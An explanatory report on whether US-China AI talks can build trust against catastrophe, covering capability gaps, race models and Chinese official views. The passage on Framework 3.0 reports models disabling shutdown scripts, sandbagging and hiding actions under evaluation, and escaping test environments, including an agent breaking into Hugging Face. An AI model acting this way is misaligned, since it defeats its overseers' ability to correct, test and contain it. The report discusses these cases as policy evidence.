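# Whether AI talks between great powers can build trust on avoiding catastrophe

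## The two AI powers, the risks and the kinds of talks

The United States and China openly compete over frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and build most of it. Both governments also say that people must stay in charge of it. On a state visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, asked that AI development stay "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). President Donald Trump had announced just before the meeting that he would not negotiate limits on the technology. But the two met again in Shenzhen that November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent used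 the term "SI", for "super intelligence", which has been the Trump administration's name for AI since September 2026 and does not imply superhuman abilities. Xi made a broader point in Shenzhen, that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The two rivals have said similar things about a technology in which each hopes to lead. But either government can make such statements while still developing the technology as fast as it can, and the other knows this. Can talking about human control still give either one a reason to trust the other, and could that trust support agreements that both keep?

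### Why these two countries

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) credits the two countries together with most of the world's progress in AI. American developers produced 50 notable AI models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT) in 2025, while Chinese developers produced 30 and South Korean developers 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If a deal bound only one of the two leaders, the other's many developers could carry on.

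The two are much further apart in computing power. Training and running frontier AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia, and thinks the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's big data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Smuggling has eased China's shortage. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled in through 2025 made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power, though its range for the smuggled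 chips is wide, from the equivalent of 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.6 million.

The smuggling exists because of American export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the chip controls began in 2020, during Trump's first term, and Joe Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. As of November 2026, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a license was Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on November 16, The Straits Times reported, also targeting overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power they could not buy.

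Although China has much less hardware, its models are only months behind. Estimates of the gap depend on who measures it and what they measure.

The smallest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026). It measures a model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model (one whose maker keeps it on its own servers) first scored as well on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading Chinese model in the comparison was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot made Kimi available for download on November 4. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so it depends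 as much on release dates as on skill.

Other measurements put China further behind. In the spring of 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, evaluated a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, cites an Epoch AI comparison that found a gap of six to seven months for another Chinese model, GLM 5.3. It also gives scores from a different index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47. The firm that runs the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware thinks the overall gap may widen to nine months as rented chips get scarcer and American companies get better at stopping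 others from copying their models, but this projection could easily be wrong.

The gap looks even larger in hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in web-browser software into working attacks. The best American models became able to run any code they chose in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

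A fair estimate for the end of 2026 is that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to eight months, and probably by more in hacking. This estimate covers only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and no outside test can measure the gap between the two countries' unreleased systems. Trump has argued that stricter regulation at home could let China overtake the United States, which is at least conceivable when the lead is a matter of months.

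### Closed models and open weights

The two industries also hand out their work differently. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Most leading American companies keep theirs. Customers send questions to the company's computers and get answers back, which is how Claude and ChatGPT work. With an open-weight model, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models*, the developer releases the weights for anyone to download and run. (An open-source model, strictly speaking, comes with its training data and code as well. Journalists often use the two terms interchangeably.)

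In a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. The paper, *Two Loops*, describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The split between the countries on publishing weights has exceptions. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that was about six months behind the frontier by Raschka's method, while Alibaba has not published the weights of its newest large model.

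Whether a model's weights are closed or openly released matters for any agreement about dangerous uses. A company that runs a closed model can monitor what customers do with it, refuse some requests and shut it down. Nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, days before Moonshot planned to release its weights, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into computers. The testers had turned off the safeguards on the American models to see what they could do at full strength, but the public versions have them on.

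The US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American systems, ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The accusation concerns distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation, and the Chinese government replies that the United States is trying to hold down Chinese companies and build a monopoly.

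### Four dangers

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or disruption on a very large scale, with human extinction as the extreme case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts these risks into four categories: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the locking-in of harmful conditions such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants an international halt to frontier AI. Their list is useful even to people who don't want a halt, but for talks between two rivals, the last two categories need to be narrowed to wars that begin with an AI error and domination by the other side.

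Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Barnett and Scher regard it as the default result if companies soon build AI that far surpasses people, and they think it would probably end in extinction. Someone who thinks it much less likely can still consider it a danger. An American or Chinese company could cause it unintentionally while trying to build something useful, and the harm could spread beyond the country where the mistake happened.

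Misuse requires a person with bad aims, such as a terrorist who gets an AI system's help with a biological weapon or a criminal who uses one to shut down hospitals. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of very capable models to make misuse much worse, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look easier to build than to defend against. There is some direct evidence on hacking. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in one of its ten tries. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks without human help, once someone had directed it to a network and given it access. However, the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms, so a real bank would be harder to attack.

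AI could also contribute to a war that neither government meant to start. A warning system that relies on AI might mistake a satellite launch for a missile attack when commanders have ten minutes to decide, or an armed drone might fire on a ship because its software misread a maneuver. AI could also speed up a crisis that began with something else, leaving officials less time to find out what had happened. Biden and Xi had such dangers in mind in November 2024, when they agreed that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as KIOS reported in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

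Domination by the rival is a different sort of danger because the United States and China each have reason to fear it from the other. If one state gets far enough ahead in AI, it might turn the lead into military or economic power that the other cannot resist. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and take sole control of its development worldwide. Chinese leaders would see that plan as a catastrophe in itself, and many Americans would say the same of a world run on AI from an authoritarian China. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News. In September 2026, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on safety grounds but also argued for holding back China's progress. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

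Guarding against domination can make the other dangers worse. Barnett and Scher rate the American race for sole control as low in risk of misuse, since few people would have access to the technology, but high in risk of both loss of control and war. These are the judgments of two researchers who favor a halt, and nobody has measured these risks. The ratings are plausible, though, because a government that believes it must win has less patience for safety work, and its rival has more reason to strike first.

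### Trust, checking and talks

Trust here means one state's belief that another will show restraint even when it could gain by not doing so. It does not require liking the other government or approving of how it rules. The United States would trust China in this sense if it expected Chinese labs to honor a pause in training even when breaking it would put them ahead.

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promises, so that each side needs less trust. For example, inspectors could visit a data center to check whether its owner is training a larger model than a treaty allows.

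Many summit announcements are agreements in principle, which state shared aims without definitions, obligations or ways to check compliance. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is an example. TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

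Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings of government representatives. The two governments have held such talks on AI since 2024, and in September 2026 Bessent announced a new forum for them called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue, according to the Los Angeles Times. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scientists, scholars and former officials who cannot make commitments for their governments. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from both countries have drawn up joint statements on limits that AI systems should not cross.

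Confidence-building measures are small steps that make each side's conduct easier to predict. The United States proposed one in September 2026, a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other.

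## Whether avoiding catastrophe is an interest both states share

The United States and China both have a selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere, whatever they think of each other. The usual argument for cooperation on AI starts from this shared interest, which is hard to dispute. But a government can agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and still decide that racing to develop AI is worth the risk.

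### The case that the interest is shared

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025) that China, the United States and smaller countries could now work together to prevent an AI takeover, as the Soviet Union and the United States did to prevent a nuclear war during the Cold War. In Shanghai that same month, he said countries were unlikely to cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fake videos meant to sway the public, but that no country wants AI to dominate humanity, according to RT's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. In an October 2026 interview, which 世界新聞網's *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」 辛頓：證明他對AI幾乎一無所知* summarizes in Chinese, Hinton added that countries can only gain by sharing their work on benevolent AI, because none of them wants AI to run out of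 control somewhere else.

Hinton wants joint research on how to build a superintelligent AI that has no wish to get rid of people, which he assumes it would be able to do. He is not asking for a disarmament treaty. He told One Decision that nobody will stop the development of AI, because it has too many good uses, and that one country could not monitor another's work without access to all its servers. His request is modest by the standards of arms control, since a government could join the research and keep competing to develop AI.

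Henry Kissinger, who had dealt with Moscow as secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison drew more detailed lessons from the same history in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They write that the two superpowers found "islands of shared interests" even while racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Neither wanted the bomb to spread to other states that might threaten them both. Each also feared that terrorists might get a weapon on the other's territory, so they told each other how they guarded against it. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. Later they limited missile defenses so that neither would feel it had to strike first in a crisis.

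None of this ended the arms race. The two arsenals held more than 60,000 weapons at their peak, and Kissinger and Allison conceded that no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival would use to threaten its survival, so they rejected a pause in AI development. They proposed a private meeting where Biden and Xi would each explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing about them, and how he was keeping its companies from exporting those risks.

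Jake Sullivan supports talks even though he worked hard to preserve the American lead in AI and served as Biden's national security adviser. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) sees a shared interest in preventing misuse of AI by terrorists, accidental war, loss of control of AI, and market crashes caused by automated trading.

Sullivan points out that arms control dealt mostly with threats from one state to another, while many AI threats come from terrorists or from the technology itself. That makes the shared interest in some ways stronger than it was with nuclear weapons. But restraint also requires states to give up more. Inspectors have long experience in telling a nuclear power program from a weapons program, whereas the same AI model can speed up medical research and help someone build a weapon, so a state that gives up the model because of its dangers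 also loses its benefits.

### Why a shared interest may not produce restraint

A simple game shows how two states could both fear a catastrophe and still race toward it. Each state chooses either to race or to hold back, for example by pausing the training of its most powerful systems until safeguards catch up. The numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

If both states hold back, each gets 50 points. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 90 and the other gets 20. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gets 50 because neither pulls ahead. A catastrophe leaves both with zero. The chance of catastrophe is p when one state races and q when both do. On average, a state that races alone gets 90(1 − p), a state that holds back while the other races gets 20(1 − p), and each state gets 50(1 − q) when both race.

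| Case | p | q | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain against a racer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10% | 20% | 50 | 81 | 18 | 40 |
| High risk | 50% | 60% | 50 | 45 | 10 | 20 |
| Extreme risk | 50% | 85% | 50 | 45 | 10 | 7.5 |

When the risk of catastrophe is low, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 81 by racing and 50 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 40 by racing and 18 by holding back. So both race and get 40 each, although both would have got 50 if they had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a state gains more from racing when it is certain its rival will hold back than when it expects its rival to race.

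When the risk is high, a state's best choice depends on what the other state does. If the rival holds back, restraint is worth 50 and racing is worth 45. If the rival races, restraint is worth only 10 and racing is worth 20. Suppose a state thinks there is a chance t that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 50t + 10(1 − t) on average, and racing is worth 45t + 20(1 − t). The two are equal when t is two-thirds. A state that puts the chance lower than that will race, even if it would much prefer that both hold back, and its rival faces the same calculation.

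When the risk of catastrophe is extreme, a state does better to hold back whatever the other does. If both race, catastrophe is almost certain, so even a state whose rival is racing does better to hold back and hope to avoid catastrophe (a payoff of 10) than to race too (7.5).

Trust therefore decides the outcome only in the high-risk case. When the risk is low, both states race however much they trust each other, and when it is extreme, neither needs any trust to stop. In this game, a change in how states judge the risk can do more than a change in how they judge each other's intentions, which is what diplomats tend to mean by trust. If both states raised their estimates by ten points from the high-risk case, to 60% and 70%, each would need to be only one-third sure that the other will hold back, rather than two-thirds. A state that started at low risk would have to raise its estimates much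 more, because with these payoffs it won't hold back, even for a rival it trusts completely, until it puts the risk of racing alone above about 44%.

That is far higher than the risk cited in most warnings about AI. Hinton has put the chance of human extinction over the coming decades at 10% to 20%, which looks more like the low-risk case, where everybody races. Yet he considers those odds intolerable. In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he said that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

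The two views differ because the game scores a catastrophe as zero, as if extinction meant only that a state had lost its stake. If a catastrophe counts as minus 400, racing alone scores 41 even at the low-risk odds, less than the 50 from mutual restraint, and a state whose rival is racing also does better by holding back than by racing. Two governments could agree on the odds and still choose differently because one thinks of a catastrophe as a very bad year and the other as the end of the country. Talks would have to cover how bad the worst outcome is as well as how likely it is.

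### What models of AI races add

Real states can choose how carefully to race as well as whether to race, and several researchers have modeled how much care competitors would take.

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

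Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. In one case, there are two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, which means that the greatest possible advantage in skill is worth twice as much as skipping every precaution. Their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, even its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if each also knows its rival's, so knowing more about a rival can raise the danger.

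Races are dangerous when they are close, and a team that can see its rival's skill knows when that is. In a close race, the leader cuts its precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by cutting further. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too.

Enmity and the number of teams also matter a good deal. Halving the enmity lowers the 33% to about 19% and the 42% to about 23%. If five teams compete instead of two, with full enmity and full knowledge, the chance of disaster rises to 67%. That is worrying because several companies in each country are racing one another, in addition to the race between the two governments.

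In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and reached a less pessimistic result about information. They call a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When enmity is high and the race is very decisive, knowing a rival's capability still makes the race more dangerous. In less decisive races it makes the race safer, because states often find that they are far apart in capability and compete less fiercely.

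The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviets had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that reliable information might have prevented this buildup. In contrast, information started the satellite race. President Dwight Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite program as urgent until Sputnik went up in October 1957 and showed how far the Soviets had come. The first American satellite followed four months later. Both cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and other things were going on in each.

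AI development at the end of 2026 has some features of a dangerous race. The two countries' best public models are only months apart, and both sides know it. If the first company to automate AI research could pull away from everyone else, as some in the industry expect, the race would also be highly decisive. Talks in which each government revealed its most capable secret systems might then do harm. Information about accidents or safeguards seems safer to share, because it usually reveals less about who is ahead. But secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues admit in a footnote.

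Both of these models treat the race as a single contest, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models it over time. Two states gradually learn about a new technology, and in each period they can deploy what they have or wait until they understand it better. If the two are bitter enemies and the state that is behind has a fair chance of winning with what it has, it gambles by deploying early, because cutting corners is its only way to win. It would take less risk if it caught up. A state that is behind tends to give up if it has no real chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing.

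China is months behind and short of chips, so it could be a frustrated but capable laggard. Stafford and colleagues caution that their result is not advice to widen or narrow the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

They also found a case similar to the high-risk one in the game above. When the temptation to cut corners is moderate, the same race can end well or badly, because each state refrains from the riskiest deployments only if it expects the other to do the same.

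None of these models can estimate how likely an AI disaster is. They treat each state as a single rational decision-maker and assume that a disaster would hurt both sides. Someone who rejects that assumption, or thinks that governments don't act on it, has little reason to accept their conclusions.

### Relative gains

Many officials judge AI by what their country gains compared with its rival. Trump, for example, talks of winning. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September 2026 that hurried regulation would lose the race to China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust* (2026). This view has some merit. The newsletter post *artificial intelligence arms control* argues that a state needs its own cutting-edge AI to remain a great power. If that is right, an agreement that made both countries richer and safer could still leave one of them vulnerable to the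 other.

Concerns about relative gains seriously weaken the case for restraint. If a state subtracts a fraction of its rival's points from its own, one-eighth is enough in the high-risk case to cancel the advantage of mutual restraint, and any larger fraction makes the state race even against a rival certain to hold back. A state that cared only about the gap in points would race at any risk short of certainty, since a catastrophe would leave the two even. But the objection weakens as the danger grows. If a single racer had an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the state would have to subtract about 70% of its rival's points before it preferred to race. Officials who talk about winning probably assume a much lower risk.

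A freeze also affects the two sides differently because it keeps the leader ahead. Each government suspects that safety rules would favor the other, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* (2026). They can't both be right about the same agreement, though they may have different agreements in mind. One possible remedy is a pact, described by Stafford and Trager (2022) in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides would keep such a pact out of self-interest.

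Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wants the United States to build up its lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. This is the most careful version of the case for racing, and the models partly support it, because the leader has room to be cautious when both sides can see that the gap is large. But a lead of a few months gives little room, and a longer one may make the laggard desperate, as Stafford and colleagues describe, before it makes the laggard give up. The leader would also have to slow down once ahead, and its rival has no particular reason to believe that it would.

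### Different estimates of the risk

The two states may also have different incentives. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that leading American companies think AI may soon improve itself faster than people can follow. Chinese companies, which have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, believe this is a long way off, and policymakers in Beijing seem to agree. They may therefore see little reason to slow down.

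Suppose American officials accept the high-risk numbers and Chinese officials the low-risk ones. China races, because by its own estimate racing is better whatever the United States does. The United States foresees this and races too, because it then gets 20 points instead of 10. Both would race even if they were honest with each other about their intentions.

Doubt about whether both states have an interest in avoiding catastrophe seems a more serious obstacle than mistrust, but it may also be easier to overcome, since evidence about AI can persuade people who don't trust each other. Warnings alone probably won't persuade them, because if a warning makes one country slow down, its rival gains. Some American politicians already suspect that Beijing enjoys watching the United States scare itself. Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Sullivan notes that views range from AI as a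 normal technology that will take decades to spread to an explosion of superhuman ability within a few years. Chan does see some scope for cooperation, because both countries fear cyberattacks and runaway systems.

### When the rival's victory looks as bad as extinction

CBS News reported that Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that "if there are gonna be killer robots", they had better be American ones. Many people sincerely hold the position behind the joke. If the other side's victory meant permanent rule by a government that AI had made impossible to overthrow, a person might reasonably accept a high risk of catastrophe to prevent it.

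In the game, this means a state that holds back against a racer gets zero instead of 20. Racing is then the better response to a racer unless disaster is certain. In the high-risk case, a state now has to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back, up from 67%. In the extreme case, it used to need no trust, and now it has to be 60% sure. Mutual restraint is still possible, but the fear of losing makes it depend much more on trust, at a time when trust is especially scarce.

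Stafford and colleagues assume that disaster is worse than defeat. They suggest that the leaders of two rival states might each prefer a world run by the other to a nuclear war that annihilated both. Most people would probably agree about nuclear war, because survivors under a hostile power could still hope for change. The comparison is harder if AI could make a tyranny permanent.

Even someone who fears Chinese domination most has reason to worry about losing control of American AI. If the United States wins the race with a system it cannot control, it has not protected the world from hostile control. Fear of a rival's victory can justify building AI quickly, but not so carelessly that nobody can control it.

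### How the argument applies to the four dangers

Both states' most fully shared interest is preventing a loss of control of AI, since the harm could reach both countries wherever the mistake occurred. Estimates of this risk also differ the most, so the two states may have to agree on the danger before they can agree on restraint. The state that loses the race could also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when this is possible, both racers take less care, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other.

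Hinton's joint research on benevolent AI avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. But it could lead to what Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation, where a partial improvement in safety can tempt a state to deploy a powerful system it would otherwise have held back. They think this is less of a concern between bitter rivals, who might deploy the system anyway.

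Restraint that prevents misuse by terrorists or criminals often benefits a state whatever its rival does. A company that keeps its model from helping to design a virus protects its own country and gives up little in the AI race. Governments could compare methods for this, much as Washington and Moscow once compared ways of guarding their warheads. Restraint is harder with open-weight models, because Chinese companies compete partly by giving their models away and would lose that advantage by stopping. It is also harder with the hacking tools that states build to use on each other. Criminals have already stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the US government, as Stafford and colleagues note, yet no government seems ready to give such weapons up.

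A war that starts with an AI error benefits nobody, but preventing one can mean giving up a military advantage. Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviets invaded, because they might lose contact with him. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war. An officer today might hand decisions to AI because of the same risk of losing contact. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches probably gives up little, so each side might do it without much trust in the other. Similar restraint is riskier in conventional combat. A navy might gladly keep people in control of its drones if it expected the other navy to do the same, but refuse if it thought its sailors would face faster machines.

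Domination is the exception among the four dangers, because one state may hope for the outcome its rival fears. A shared interest in survival does not remove that conflict. At most, talks could persuade each government that the other is not seeking domination or could not achieve it. That would still help considerably, because fear of domination is a large part of enmity as the models define it, and enmity makes the other three dangers worse.

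## What each government says about losing control of AI

A shared danger affects policy only if policymakers believe in it. In public statements, Chinese officials seem more worried than American ones about losing control of AI, although the labs closest to the danger are mostly American. But governments can easily say things they don't believe, and each has its own reasons for sounding more or less worried.

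### Who speaks for Beijing

The most authoritative Chinese statement comes from Xi, and it is also the vaguest. In July 2026, he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He used nearly the same words at both his autumn meetings with Trump. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called in September for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

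Neither phrase comes with a definition. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), compiled at a security research center in Beijing, notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control". The glossary therefore uses the everyday sense, in which a machine stops following its rules or people lose the ability to direct it. This sense covers both a superintelligence that resists shutdown and an AI office assistant that deletes the wrong files.

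By loss of control, Chinese rule-makers often seem to mean something closer to the office assistant. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the same Reuters report. Xi's phrase shows that the subject has reached the top of the Chinese state, but it doesn't make clear which danger he means.

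### Framework 3.0

The most detailed official account is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The government released it on September 14, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

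TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better ones. The committee calls for close attention to whether AI will advance beyond people's ability to foresee and control it.

The committee later describes models that behave in ways their makers don't expect. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and resources that nobody gave it, and even deceive the people evaluating it. A boxed note gives examples from industry reports. Some models told to shut down disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some that noticed they were in a test did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, to get a better assessment. Others broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to raise their scores. This last example fits a July 2026 incident described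 in Mint's *AI race*, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Earlier editions were more speculative. The 2024 framework said only that nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in intelligence to that scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle, The Straits Times reported. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in that edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. By 2026 the committee was writing about things that models had reportedly done, as we would expect if it were following the evidence.

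Loss of control is still a small part of a long document. TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority, and it lists dozens of other risks, including made-up answers, biased algorithms, robots that injure people, and foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

The framework isn't binding, either. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it is guidance. It asks developers to check safety during training but gives no outside evaluator a legal right to monitor the training. China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect such a company's training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment before launch. But these rules may not cover two places where a loss of control could begin. A model that a lab uses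 only internally seems to fall outside them, and Zhao thinks that simply publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service.

### The warning in Qiushi

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a starker warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") (青原, 2026). The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

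According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Still, the editors seem to stand by it. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shortened version that appeared on the journal's website eight days after the Shenzhen meeting, repeats the sentence about human survival word for word.

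The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. 青原 complains that repeated export controls by "certain countries" erode trust and hold up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. That may be a sensible way for rivals to get used to working together, but such projects would not address a model that had escaped its makers' control.

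Other powerful officials have different fears. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in September that doesn't mention extinction, as Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. Chen's main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, followed by cyberthreats. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, so he may be more afraid of American models that obey their owners than of ones that don't.

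### What Chinese scholars want to talk about

Several well-connected Chinese scholars want talks with the United States about these dangers. Their views are not official policy but help shape the debate in China, according to the newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. The others set out their views around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing that May.

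Xiao Qian, deputy director of the center that compiled the glossary, thinks talk of an AI "race" creates mistrust and gives developers incentives that conflict with safety. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow exchanges, for example on how to test models or on exercises for an AI emergency. Xiao also fears that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

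Sun Chenghao, from the same center, wants to extend the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and work out detailed rules. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two countries need to agree on red lines instead. Sun also wants them to assess other risks together, including loss of control over AI agents.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the harder China and the United States each seek security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. Cai wants them to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept risk assessments that the United States had defined alone. Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, a condition that could make any deal on misuse harder to reach.

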